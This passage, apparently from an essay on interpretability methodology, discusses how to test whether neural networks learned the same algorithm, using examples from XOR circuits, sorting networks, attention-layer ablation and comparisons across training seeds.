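A comparison can also be biased towards similarity, so it needs a test that some accurate networks could fail. Schiffman's eigenvalue test on the Markov chain doesn't qualify, because any network that stores the current state in a three-dimensional core would pass.

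Researchers also need interventions or unfamiliar inputs for which the candidate algorithms predict different results. In the XOR example, the two circuits and the whole network all give the same yes-or-no answers, but their exact outputs differ. For sorting networks, lists of consecutive numbers can distinguish the two solutions even when ordinary lists of the same length can't.

But behaviour on unfamiliar inputs alone can't establish whether two networks learned the same algorithm. They can fail differently because they weight the same features differently, as the fur and shape readouts do. They can also both succeed using different internal mechanisms. When each layer had two heads, the networks sorted long lists whether or not they needed the second layer, so success on long lists no longer showed which solution a network had learned.

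The sorting study is convincing mainly because it combines the two kinds of test. Removing a whole attention layer doesn't require searching for a circuit, so the result for a given network doesn't depend on which of many valid circuits a researcher finds. In networks with one head per layer, this result also predicted how the network would behave on longer lists.

Gao and Gao tested their groups of heads on new prompts and against random groups, so they probably didn't choose the heads by luck. But their three models differ in design and training data, so comparing them can't show whether the strength of the gate also varies between seeds. Researchers could find out by training one of these designs several times with different seeds and counting how often each copy gives a label when none has repeated.
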